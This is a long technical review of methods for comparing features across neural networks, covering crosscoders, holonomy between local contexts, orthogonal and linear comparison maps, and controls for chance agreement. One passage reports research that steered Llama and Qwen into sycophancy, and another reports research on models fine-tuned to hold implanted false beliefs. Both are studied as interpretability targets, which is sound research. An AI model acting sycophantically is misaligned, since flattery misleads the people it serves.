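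That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines alone. Separately trained models may use different coordinates, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. We would expect low cosines even if every latent were correctly matched.

Chaudhari and colleagues then reserved some latents to have equal directions in both models and combined this with BatchTopK. The recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions, so they raised it to about 70% of the usual one. The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 exclusive to the dense model. The reserved latents had cosines near 1 between the two models' directions, as the method requires. Other latents classified as shared had low cosines, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

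The equal-direction requirement could produce these opposites. If a feature has direction p in one model and q in the other, a reserved latent can supply the average, (p + q)/2, to both. A second latent can then correct for the difference by adding (p − q)/2 in the first model and (q − p)/2 in the second. Its two vectors are exactly opposite but equally long, so its relative norm puts it in the shared group, and one feature would count as two shared latents. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is a reason not to read 18,940 as the number of features the models share.

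Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some of the dictionary's latents for each model alone. In their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each model had 6,554 exclusive latents, and the two models shared the remaining 117,964. The models tokenize text differently, so they matched stretches of text and paired the activations at the last token of each. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method pairs the first model's activation on "1989" with the second model's activation on "9".

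The shared latents worked well for translating a direction from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and found the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of those latents, weighted by similarity. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too, although no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction.

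The exclusive latents are more doubtful. On artificial data, the method found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too, including shared features labelled exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken also set the number of exclusive latents in advance, so two identical models would still receive 6,554 each. They did find a Qwen latent that controls alignment with Chinese government positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism, though the Llama latent didn't appear in every training run. They acknowledge that most of the exclusive latents reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method for screening.

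To check exclusivity independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a single affine map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each latent's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. A latent scored as highly exclusive if a language model judged the effects to be completely different. Steering with one latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while steering with its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This latent received the maximum score, but a poor map would produce the same result. They therefore claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to an exclusive latent's direction, and it may still represent the concept.

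Narrow fine-tuning makes hidden differences especially likely, because a small change barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss term for the difference between the two activations,

‖(a_tuned − a_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,base)‖²,

where the sum covers only latents outside a reserved shared group. They also train on responses that each model wrote, which makes the differences easier to detect.

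Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have an unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking. It found a latent that explained the trait in all ten cases, compared with six for reserved shared latents and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. Its training text included the fine-tuning data by default, but they report that leaving the data out made no qualitative difference.

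Another control compared a model with an identical copy of itself. A method with a fixed number of exclusive latents can't pass this test, because it would label some latents exclusive even though the models are the same. Here, every relative norm outside the shared group fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't produce exclusive features when the models don't differ.

It could still miss features that changed in other ways. The new loss term responds to both rotation and changes in strength, but Kassem and colleagues inspected only the three latents whose norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. A feature that rotated without changing strength has a relative norm of 0.5, so they would not have examined it.

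A latent that belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model, judged by its decoder norms, isn't necessarily new. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it endorsed this false claim when Kassem and colleagues added the direction of one such latent to its activations. The base model's later layers could therefore already use the feature.

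## Identity that holds only locally

On the local view, we can match features reliably only between similar contexts, and the matches need not combine into the one consistent list that a shared dictionary requires for the whole model. Similarly, neighbouring pages of an atlas agree where they overlap, but no single flat page can show the whole globe without distortion.

The view that a feature's identity holds only locally is plausible because a model may use the same direction differently in different contexts. For example, a concept's direction can reverse when the instructions change. If such changes build up gradually, a researcher who compares only neighbouring contexts could find a good match at every step even though no feature stays the same throughout.

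### Holonomy in three contexts

Suppose we study two directions at one layer in contracts, business letters and news reports. Matching contracts to letters leaves directions unchanged, as does matching letters to news, but matching news back to contracts rotates them by 30°. After all three matches, a feature that starts at (1, 0) in contracts comes back as (0.87, 0.50).

This net change around a closed loop is called the holonomy. It makes the contracts feature's match in the news reports ambiguous. Matching through letters gives the direction (1, 0), but reversing the direct match from news to contracts gives a direction 30° away. We accepted all three matches, so we have no reason to prefer either answer. When the result depends on the route, a claim that two features are the same has to specify the route as well as the two endpoints.

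Chaining matches between layers raised a similar problem, which exact Jacobians avoid because the model computes each layer from earlier ones. No such computation connects two separate contexts, such as a contract and a news report, so matches between contexts may disagree with one another.

To measure holonomy, we multiply the matrices for the matches in order around the loop. If the product is h and each context has k coordinates, the normalised defect is

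D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k),

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, h − I has two entries of −0.134 and two of size 0.5, so its size is 0.73. Dividing by √4 gives a defect of 0.37.

For a random rotation, the expected defect is about 1. The squared norm ‖h − I‖² expands to 2k − 2 tr(h), where the trace tr(h) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a random rotation averages zero, which leaves 2k. A defect of 1 therefore means that a direction typically returns with no relation to where it started. Reversing every direction gives a larger defect, 1.41. If every direction turns by the same angle θ, the defect is √(1 − cos θ), which lets us convert scores into angles.

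### An atlas of clusters

In March 2026, Javidnia looked for holonomy at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, as follows:

1. Record about 200,000 token activations from encyclopedia articles, web pages and code, and group them into 128 clusters. Each cluster serves as a context.
2. In each cluster, use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 32 perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. These form the columns of the cluster's basis, B, and an activation x has the local coordinates Bᵀx.
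3. Link clusters whose centres are close. For each linked pair u and v, collect the activations on their boundary, meaning those whose two nearest centres are u and v.
4. Fit a matrix that predicts an activation's coordinates in v from its coordinates in u, then replace it with the nearest orthogonal matrix, Q. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles.
5. Calculate a second map, P, directly from the two bases, as the orthogonal matrix nearest to BᵥᵀBᵤ.
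6. Compare the maps. Their shearing is ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k), which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they are exact opposites.
7. Form the edge defect g = PᵀQ for each link, and multiply the edge defects around loops to get the holonomy.

The mean shearing was 0.20, equivalent to a disagreement of about 23° in every direction. The mean holonomy was 0.554, equivalent to turning every direction by 46°.

Some fitted maps nearly erase a direction, which makes the nearest orthogonal matrix unreliable. Javidnia filtered out links whose maps shrank some direction below a threshold:

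| Threshold | Links left | Loops left | Mean holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 84 | 0.554 |
| 0.010 | 129 | 46 | 0.517 |
| 0.015 | 90 | 29 | 0.508 |
| 0.020 | 75 | 17 | 0.456 |

Javidnia suggests that unreliable links inflate the holonomy. But filtering out links doesn't change the maps that remain, so the average is lower because it is taken over different loops, and only 17 loops are left at the strictest setting.

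The score is at least reproducible, staying between 0.537 and 0.576 when Javidnia used 64 or 256 clusters and halved the number of local directions. Sampling noise isn't its main cause, since increasing the sample from 256 to 4,000 activations per link lowered one loop's score only from 0.486 to 0.445. Across layers of Llama, the mean ranged from 0.430 at layer 12 to 0.668 at layer 4. At layer 16, it was 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B.

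Javidnia also measured jamming, or crowding within a single cluster. The jamming index divides the typical number of active features by the effective number of directions that matter to the model's predictions. In 35 of 40 Llama clusters, a mathematical bound guaranteed some interference between features. But the index correlated with measured interference only in Llama (0.63, compared with 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma). Crowding might be a reason to use separate local dictionaries, but we can't infer from it whether matches between those dictionaries conflict.

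### What the spanning-tree theorem establishes

A network of clusters can contain very many loops, so Javidnia uses a theorem to reduce the work. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the clusters without forming a loop. Working outwards from one cluster, we can choose coordinates that make the matrix on every tree link the identity. Each remaining link completes exactly one loop with the tree, and in these coordinates its matrix equals the holonomy of that loop.

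In the three-context example, the links from contracts to letters and from letters to news form a tree, and the remaining link, between news and contracts, carries the whole 30°. Different coordinates could move the 30° to another link but not remove it. Llama's largest connected group has 90 clusters and 173 links. A tree connecting the clusters uses 89 of those links, and each of the other 84 closes a loop that has to be checked.

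Javidnia confirmed numerically that the tree links became the identity to within about 0.00002, and that the remaining links matched the loop products even more closely. He presents this as support for the claim that holonomy isn't an artefact of coordinates. However, the check tests only the code. The theorem is pure algebra, so any orthogonal matrices would pass, whether or not they came from a language model, provided that the reverse of each link has the inverse matrix. The control with random bases, described below, also passed.

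### Whether the score depends on the bases

A loop product makes sense only if each matrix gives its output in the coordinates that the next matrix takes as input. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (Grover and Bourgerie, 2026) defines holonomy this way, as an ordered product of maps from one node to the next. If we change the coordinates at an intermediate node, the maps into and out of that node both change, and the two changes cancel in the product.

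Javidnia's edge defect doesn't have this property. Q takes coordinates from u to v, and Pᵀ takes them back to u, so g starts and ends in the coordinates of u. The next edge defect in the loop acts on the coordinates of v, but the vector is still in those of u.

The choice of basis can determine whether the score is zero. Suppose the edge defects around a loop of three clusters are rotations of 30°, 30° and 0°. Their product is a 60° rotation, with a score of 0.71. If we reverse the sign of one basis vector in the second cluster, the second edge defect becomes a rotation of −30° while the others stay the same. The product is then the identity, and the score is 0. Both bases are equally valid because PCA leaves these signs arbitrary.

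Javidnia's proof that the score doesn't depend on the bases assumes that a change of coordinates turns g into UᵥgUᵤᵀ, where Uᵤ and Uᵥ are the changes at clusters u and v. That is correct for Q and for P, but g is PᵀQ, which becomes UᵤgUᵤᵀ. The reported averages may still be stable, but an individual loop's score depends on the choice of bases, so it has no definite meaning. Shearing doesn't have this problem, because it compares two maps with the same start and end. Multiplying the fitted maps Q around the loop would also give a score that doesn't depend on the bases.

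### Features as families of local directions

A second paper, by Javidnia (2026), in *Semantic Sections*, follows a single direction through maps that run from cluster to cluster, which avoids the coordinate problem. It proposes that a feature is a family of local directions, one per cluster, linked by these maps. The paper calls such a family a semantic section and sorts the families into four types:

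| Type | Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalizable | Matches along links and returns nearly unchanged around loops | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Twisted | Matches along links but returns changed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tree-local | Matches along links, with no loops to test | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Fragile | Everything else | 32 | 16 | 40 |

Only the first two types are relevant to holonomy, and they differ little in Llama. The globalizable family returns rotated by about 18° and the twisted family by about 22°, and the cut-off between them is 20°. The test also ignores sign, so a direction that came back exactly reversed would count as unchanged, although a reversal is one of the clearest ways for a feature's use to change between contexts.

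Javidnia reports that the method identifies members of the same family perfectly, whereas cosine similarity mostly fails. Among 1,221 pairs of local directions from Gemma's globalizable families, only 19.6% had a cosine of at least 0.3. But the method also defined the families, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The result shows that most of the linked directions have low cosine similarity, but establishing that they represent the same feature would require independent evidence, such as similar effects when we steer with them.

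### What the local maps add

All 128 clusters lie in the activation space of one layer of one model, so we can carry a direction from any cluster to any other without changing it. The direction is then also unchanged after any loop through the clusters. This identity map also matches how the model works, because the next layer applies the same weights to activations in every cluster. Anyone who claims that feature identity holds only locally therefore has to explain why we should replace this consistent rule with fitted maps that conflict.

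To find out where the conflict comes from, let z be an activation's coordinates in cluster u, and let r be the part of the activation that the 32 directions of u leave out. The activation is Bᵤz + r, so its coordinates in v are

Bᵥᵀx = BᵥᵀBᵤz + Bᵥᵀr.

The first term is the direct comparison of bases that gives P. A map fitted to predict the left side from z picks up this term, plus whatever part of Bᵥᵀr z can predict. Apart from a small effect of the fitting method, P and Q can differ only because what u leaves out is correlated with what it keeps. If every cluster used the same 32 directions, or kept all 3,072, the maps would agree and every edge defect would be the identity. The measured holonomy therefore depends on summarising each cluster with its own small set of directions.

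Local maps can still reveal something that the identity map hides. In *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian*, Singer and Wu (2011) use them to study data on a curved surface inside a flat space. They use local PCA to estimate a basis for the directions along the surface at each point, then align the bases of neighbouring points with the nearest orthogonal matrix. For nearby points, this alignment approximates parallel transport, which moves an arrow along a surface without twisting it.

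Suppose we carry a north-pointing arrow from a globe's equator to the pole, down to the equator a quarter of the way round to the east, and back along the equator to the start. Even if we keep it flat against the surface and never turn it along the way, it ends up pointing east. We could have kept its direction fixed in three-dimensional space, but then it wouldn't have stayed flat against the surface. The 90° turn comes from the globe's curvature. If we define a feature as a direction in which activations vary locally, a similar turn could affect whether we count it as the same feature.

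Javidnia's P uses the same alignment as Singer and Wu. But the edge defect PᵀQ measures how far the fitted map Q departs from that alignment, so it leaves out the curvature that P captures. If Q equalled P everywhere on the globe, the score would be 0 despite the 90° turn.

### What to compare 0.554 with

As a control, Javidnia replaced each cluster's PCA basis with 32 random perpendicular directions. The mean holonomy rose to 1.002 and the median shearing rose from 0.21 to 0.64. We would expect a holonomy of about 1 because two random sets of 32 directions in 3,072 dimensions barely overlap, so the map P between them is close to a random rotation.

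The control shows that neighbouring PCA bases have much more in common than random ones, but not that 0.554 is a surprising amount of holonomy. The average link has a mismatch of about 23°, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.92 between a direction and its image. If these ordinary mismatches are unrelated, the cosines multiply along a loop, and a loop of four or five links would have a holonomy of 0.54 to 0.59, which is about the reported mean.

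Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, used randomly shuffled paraphrases as a more relevant control. They connected five paraphrases of each of 60 facts in a ring and added loops through facts of the same type, such as facts about capital cities. Each sentence had its own local basis, and fitted orthogonal maps connected the bases. Before normalisation, the loops scored 2.5 to 3.1 (0.63 to 0.78 on Javidnia's scale), where a random rotation would score 4. But the scores for shuffled paraphrases were not significantly different for any model, so a loop can score well below a random rotation even if its contexts don't share a meaning.

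A related measure, which uses pairs of paraphrases at two neighbouring layers, was more successful. It is based on how much of the disagreement between sites remains after the best separate adjustment to each site. Six models ranked in nearly the same order on this measure as on fragility under steering, with a rank correlation of 0.90. After a random vector was added to its activations, Llama 2 7B, the most fragile model, still stated 4.2% of the tested facts, compared with 39.4% for Mistral 7B.

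This is a useful hint about steering, but it comes from only six models and doesn't demonstrate holonomy. The same fitted map takes both paraphrases from one layer to the next, so a vector taken around the square returns unchanged. Grant and Wang note that the measure would be zero if that map were the identity.

### Loops in input space

In *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (January 2026), which predates Javidnia's atlas, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis looked for holonomy in image classifiers by changing the input along a loop. For each test image, they took the plane in which its 512 nearest training images vary most and placed 12 points on a small circle in that plane. As the input moves around the circle, the network's activations also trace a loop.

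For each step, they collected a cloud of stored activations near the midpoint between the two successive activations. They found the rotation that best aligned the cloud at the start of the step with the cloud at the end. They then multiplied the 12 rotations together. Their normalisation differs from Javidnia's, and a random rotation of the whole space would score 0.71.

With a circle of radius 0.1, the first hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits scored 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the second scored 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Two layers of a larger network for colour photographs scored 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis interpret these values as small but real curvature, because the scores usually increased with the radius.

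The controls suggest otherwise. One run scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ when every point on the loop was the same image. In the same experiment, actual loops with radii up to 0.02 scored slightly less. A network without nonlinearities, which should score exactly zero, scored 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ in one set of runs. Other runs gave lower noise floors, but most of the main results are within a few multiples of these values.

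The scores are near zero because the published algorithm uses the same neighbours and the same centre for both ends of a step. This is meant to reduce noise, but it makes the two clouds identical, and the best rotation from a cloud to itself is the identity, whatever the network does. The paper's proof that linear networks score zero relies only on this fact, so it also applies to nonlinear networks. We would expect rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic to produce scores near 10⁻⁷.

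In one comparison that stands out from this floor, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis moved a digit one pixel at a time around a square. A network designed to treat shifted images alike scored 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, while one whose design breaks this symmetry scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding errors might account for the difference, since they can grow when a cloud barely varies in some directions. The difference could also be real if the code departs from the published algorithm, although the paper describes the two as matching.

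Choosing separate neighbours for the two ends of each step raised the score to 0.222, but this isn't a better measurement because the alignment then pairs activations of unrelated images.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also report that holonomy correlates with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Across 20 training runs, the correlation between holonomy and accuracy under a standard attack was 0.81. After they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlation fell to 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few runs. The runs with the highest holonomy came from a training method that left the network with 12% accuracy on ordinary images, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

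### Whether a network uses its holonomy

Even a sound measurement of holonomy wouldn't show that holonomy affects what a network does. Grover and Bourgerie tested whether it does in sheaf neural networks, which process graphs and learn a rotation for every link. They trained the networks to count triangles. Route dependence could plausibly help with this task because a triangle is the shortest loop with its own holonomy.

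Training did produce holonomy, and the average turn around a triangle grew from 0.02 radians with 30 training graphs to 0.78 radians, or about 45°, with 3,000. When Grover and Bourgerie replaced the learned rotations with ones that cancelled around every loop, networks trained on 1,000 or more graphs made much larger errors. But shuffling the rotations between links did similar damage without removing holonomy. Networks trained from the start with identity maps could count triangles more accurately than those that learned rotations, and networks with more holonomy didn't count better.

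A comparable experiment on language models would carry a steering vector from one context to another by two routes and check which of the resulting vectors, if either, keeps the original effect. It should also test the unchanged vector, because that may work better than both.

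## How much freedom a comparison map may have

Suppose two models have the same features, but the second stores each one at 90° to its direction in the first. A researcher who compares the directions directly will report that every feature has vanished. If any map at all is allowed, the researcher will find every feature in the second model, but could also get spurious matches in a network with random weights. The first dispute among the five views is how much freedom to allow between these extremes.

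### What each kind of map preserves

Most comparisons use one of four classes of map, each of which includes the one before it.

| Permitted map | What it preserves | Adjustable numbers for activations with 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of coordinates | The values of individual units | None, only an ordering |
| Orthogonal | Lengths and angles | 130,816 |
| Invertible linear | Whether a linear reader can recover a feature | 262,144 |
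| Invertible nonlinear | Whether two activations differ | No limit |

The last step, allowing nonlinear maps, gives up the most. Suppose one model has two coordinates, f and n, which are 1 or −1 depending on whether a text is French and whether it is news. Another model stores f and the product fn. The second model still has the information about news, because f times fn is n, but no linear readout can recover it. If nonlinear maps are allowed, the news feature counts as present in both models.

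Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for allowing only orthogonal maps. If a network's initial weights favour no direction, rotating its activations by a fixed matrix doesn't change how likely different training runs are, but stretching them does. Networks that start from different random values also tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and a measure that ignores stretching can't distinguish this from agreement only on directions in which they vary little.

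But allowing any orthogonal map can also give too much freedom. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling an image's pixels is an orthogonal map, although it destroys the spatial structure that an image network needs. Removing irrelevant coordinates may do no harm, but it isn't invertible, so no orthogonal map can do it. The paper instead uses model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained map and checks whether the combined network still works. The researcher still has to choose which maps to allow.

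### Agreement by chance

With too few samples, a linear map can match anything to anything. Let X hold the activations of n tokens at one site, one per row, and let Y hold the activations of the same tokens at the other. If each activation in X has at least n entries and the rows of X are linearly independent, then

M = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

gives XM = Y exactly, because XXᵀ cancels its own inverse. This works for any Y, including random numbers. For Gemma 2 2B, a perfect fit on 2,000 tokens would therefore mean nothing. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result: under the same conditions, a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps gives every representation the same score.

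Orthogonal maps can't match every pair of representations exactly, but they can come close when there are few samples. Unrelated high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can bring one set of them close to any other such set with the same lengths. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that chance similarity grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples for comparisons that use orthogonal maps too.

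Testing a map on tokens that played no part in fitting it exposes most of these false matches. Gröger and colleagues add a control that estimates how much similarity to expect by chance:

1. Score the similarity with the correct pairing of samples.
2. Shuffle the samples in one model, so that the pairs no longer correspond, and calculate the score again, including any fitting.
3. Repeat the shuffle K times. If m of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(K + 1).

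With 99 shuffles, none of which does as well as the correct pairing, the p-value is 0.01.

The control has to include any search for the best layers. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 scores can be high by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore applies each shuffle to every layer and picks the best pair again. This correction removed much of the evidence that larger models converge on the same overall geometry. The models still placed the same examples near each other, but the distances between examples did not match.

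When a map is nonlinear, even a test on new data can fail to rule out a false match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare networks with simple algorithms by using a map to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. They prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations. This lets the map work like a lookup table.

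Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, for a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Swapping a variable between two prompts changed the output as the algorithm predicted in 100% of cases, although the models had learned nothing. The maps also worked on unseen test data. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for flexible maps. However, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, so a map's complexity may be informative even when its accuracy isn't.

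### Fitting the best rotation

Finding the best orthogonal map between two sets of paired activations is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. After subtracting the mean from each set, we look for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖²:

1. Expand the square. Since R preserves lengths, ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr is the trace. Only the last term depends on R, so we need to maximise tr(RᵀXᵀY).
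2. Use singular value decomposition to write XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative.
3. The trace then equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1.
4. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

The solution UVᵀ may include a reflection. If it does and we want a pure rotation, we reverse the sign of the column of U that corresponds to the smallest singular value σ.

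In the earlier two-dimensional example, Procrustes fitting would recover the 90° rotation from ordinary activations. But the formula also returns a best rotation when X and Y are unrelated, so getting one isn't evidence of a match.

### Separately trained models

Models trained from different random starting values are the hard case, because each can end up with its own coordinates. The independent researcher Jordan McCann argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) that a single rotation accounts for most of the difference.

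McCann tested this on two kinds of model. The first was a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads bracket sequences, tracks their nesting depth and checks whether the brackets match. The five models in the main group shared the same frozen input and output weights, so only the layers in between could differ. The second was Pythia-70m, a small language model with nine publicly available versions that share no weights. In each case, he trained an SAE on one model, applied it to another, and then repeated the test after a Procrustes rotation.

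| | Toy models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in an activation | 64 | 512 |
| Average best cosine between decoder directions | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of latents' firing without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.009 to 0.075 |
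| Correlation of latents' firing after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

High decoder similarity doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will work on another model. The cosines suggest that the models have nearly the same features in the same directions, but without the rotation, the SAE usually reconstructed the other model's activations worse than always guessing the mean would have.

A rotation could produce most of the recovery by lining up the directions in which the two models' activations vary most, without matching individual features. The SAE also achieved an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations. Firing correlations are a more direct test of whether individual features match, and they stayed low. In Pythia, only 15% to 51% of latents, depending on the site, had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation.

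Overfitting probably does not explain the recovery. The paper does not describe a separate test batch, but its Pythia sample of 65,536 tokens is large for activations with 512 entries.

In Pythia, reconstruction recovered the least before the first layer, because activations there vary in very few directions. Firing correlations were lowest after the last layer, because each model's activations there have to suit its own output weights. McCann suggests that the models still differ there in some way other than rotation.

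The experiments applied steering vectors only without rotation, although the abstract says that one rotation also transfers them. In the toy models, a vector that shifted the nesting depth worked equally well in other models, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. Another vector needed about four times the strength. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure gives only the size of a change in predictions, not its direction. His forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the benefit of rotating steering vectors among the predictions still to test.

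### Whether the rotations are random

McCann also makes the stronger claim that the rotations between Pythia models look like uniformly random draws from all possible rotations. Their mean distance from the identity was 31.99. By the same calculation as for holonomy, a random rotation in 512 dimensions should be about √1,024 = 32 from the identity.

Since the distance depends only on the trace, this agreement shows just that the trace is close to zero. A map that left 256 directions unchanged and reversed the other 256 would have a distance of exactly 32, even though half the directions would be the same in both models.

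To rule out such cases, McCann examined the rotations' eigenvalues, which give the angles through which they turn different planes, and found the spread expected of random rotations. But a map that shifts every coordinate one place along, and moves the last to the front, also has evenly spread angles and a distance of 32. McCann's rotations weren't close to any reordering of the coordinates, which rules out this shift, but the same shift in another set of coordinates might not be close to a reordering either. The reported p-value of 1.000 adds little, because the test assumes that the angles are independent, and the angles of a random rotation are more evenly spread than independent angles would be.

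Failed fits can also look random. In directions where activations barely vary, noise largely determines what the fitted rotation does. Evidence that a rotation matches two models has to come from how well it reconstructs activations and when features fire.

The claim is plausible in advance, given Kornblith and colleagues' argument that initial weights have no preferred direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the high decoder cosines. If two models used randomly rotated coordinates, the best match for a direction among 4,096 unrelated latents would typically have a cosine below 0.2, not above 0.9. The cosines may be high because the SAEs began with the same starting values and many latents hardly moved during training. Training the SAEs from different starting values would test this.

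In the forum post, McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the randomness claim and of a single comparison between two stages of training. From step 3,000 to step 143,000 of one Pythia run, the rotation had a distance of 16.81, equivalent to turning every direction by about 44°. Applying the rotation raised the SAE's explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the model the SAE was trained on, so rotation explained much of the change but not all.

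McCann also says that earlier work on whether models share features relied on decoder cosine, but one of the papers he cites did not. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents by how they fired, then compared their decoder directions with measures that ignore rotation. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, one such measure was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Across their experiments, they typically kept only about 20% of the pairs, after discarding those that fired on punctuation, had no top tokens in common or shared a latent with another pair. The result is good evidence that the models share a subset of features, but not that they share a whole dictionary.

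A low match rate between models doesn't prove that their features differ. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. Comparisons between models therefore need a baseline from SAEs trained with different seeds on one model.

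### One layer or several

When two models have different numbers of layers, a comparison also has to specify which layers to match. Layers are usually paired by relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model is compared with a layer halfway through the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each target layer draw on all the source layers. A small network uses the source activations to assign a weight to every source layer. It then adds the weighted activations and translates the sum into the target model's coordinates.

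These maps were trained on about 1,000 prompts, using only the activation at each prompt's last token, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so an ordinary linear map from one of its layers could have fitted all the training prompts perfectly, and the maps therefore have to be judged on the 300 test prompts.

On those prompts, the map's prediction was closer to the true target activation than to any other in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the models' relative depths. With relative-depth pairing, the figure was 69% to 76%. But more freedom didn't always help, since an unstructured network that took in all the source layers at once did much worse.

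The learned maps mostly matched layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. The weights also varied from prompt to prompt, and maps with fixed weights performed worse. If this reflects how the models work, pairing layers one to one could miss a feature's counterpart when it lies in a nearby layer or in a different layer for each prompt.

The map may draw on a band of layers even if a feature has only one counterpart, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information and combining them may simply reduce noise. Sudakov and colleagues found that keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer hurt performance, but they had trained the map to use all the layers. A fairer comparison would use a new map trained on the best single source layer. The retrieval test measures whether a map can identify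 a prompt, which it could do without carrying over every feature.

### Tests on new data

Comparing activations can't settle how much freedom a map should have, because models with similar representations can still produce different outputs, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes. A better test would be to choose the class of map in advance, fit the map on one set of texts and then leave it unchanged. The mapped reader would have to detect the feature in new texts, and the mapped direction would have to change the second model's output in the same way the original direction changed the first model's.

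Sudakov and colleagues come closest to this. They transferred both steering vectors and a probe that detects false answers, and both worked better with their maps than with the alternatives. The probe's advantage was modest. It scored 0.66 to 0.69 with their maps and 0.65 to 0.66 with the best alternative, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

McCann's forum post proposes a much weaker test, in which the rotation account would fail if rotating a large model's activations didn't improve the SAE's reconstruction. Unrotated reconstructions are often worse than guessing the mean, so a rotation could pass this test without carrying over any feature correctly. A stricter test would compare each transported vector with three others: the original vector without a map, the same vector carried by a map fitted to shuffled pairs, and a vector derived directly from the second model.

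Running this test with each class of map would show how much freedom the comparison needs. If orthogonal maps did as well as general linear ones, there would be no reason to allow stretching. If general linear maps did better, the features would still be linearly readable, but the angles between them and their relative strengths would have changed. If only a nonlinear map passed, and it failed on an untrained network, the second model would have the information but might not have the same feature.

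## Whether splitting and merging happen in the model or in the dictionary

A good map between two sites can't show why one latent at the first site corresponds to several at the second. The model may have begun to represent the feature in separate parts, or it may represent the feature as before and the two SAEs have divided the same activations differently. The second dispute among the five views is how to tell these cases apart. A shared dictionary doesn't avoid this problem, because a crosscoder's loss can also split one feature into two.

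We can measure how much the dictionary contributes by keeping the model, layer and text fixed and changing only the SAE. Any splitting, merging or vanishing of features must then come from the dictionary, and we see a lot of it.

### The first-letter experiments

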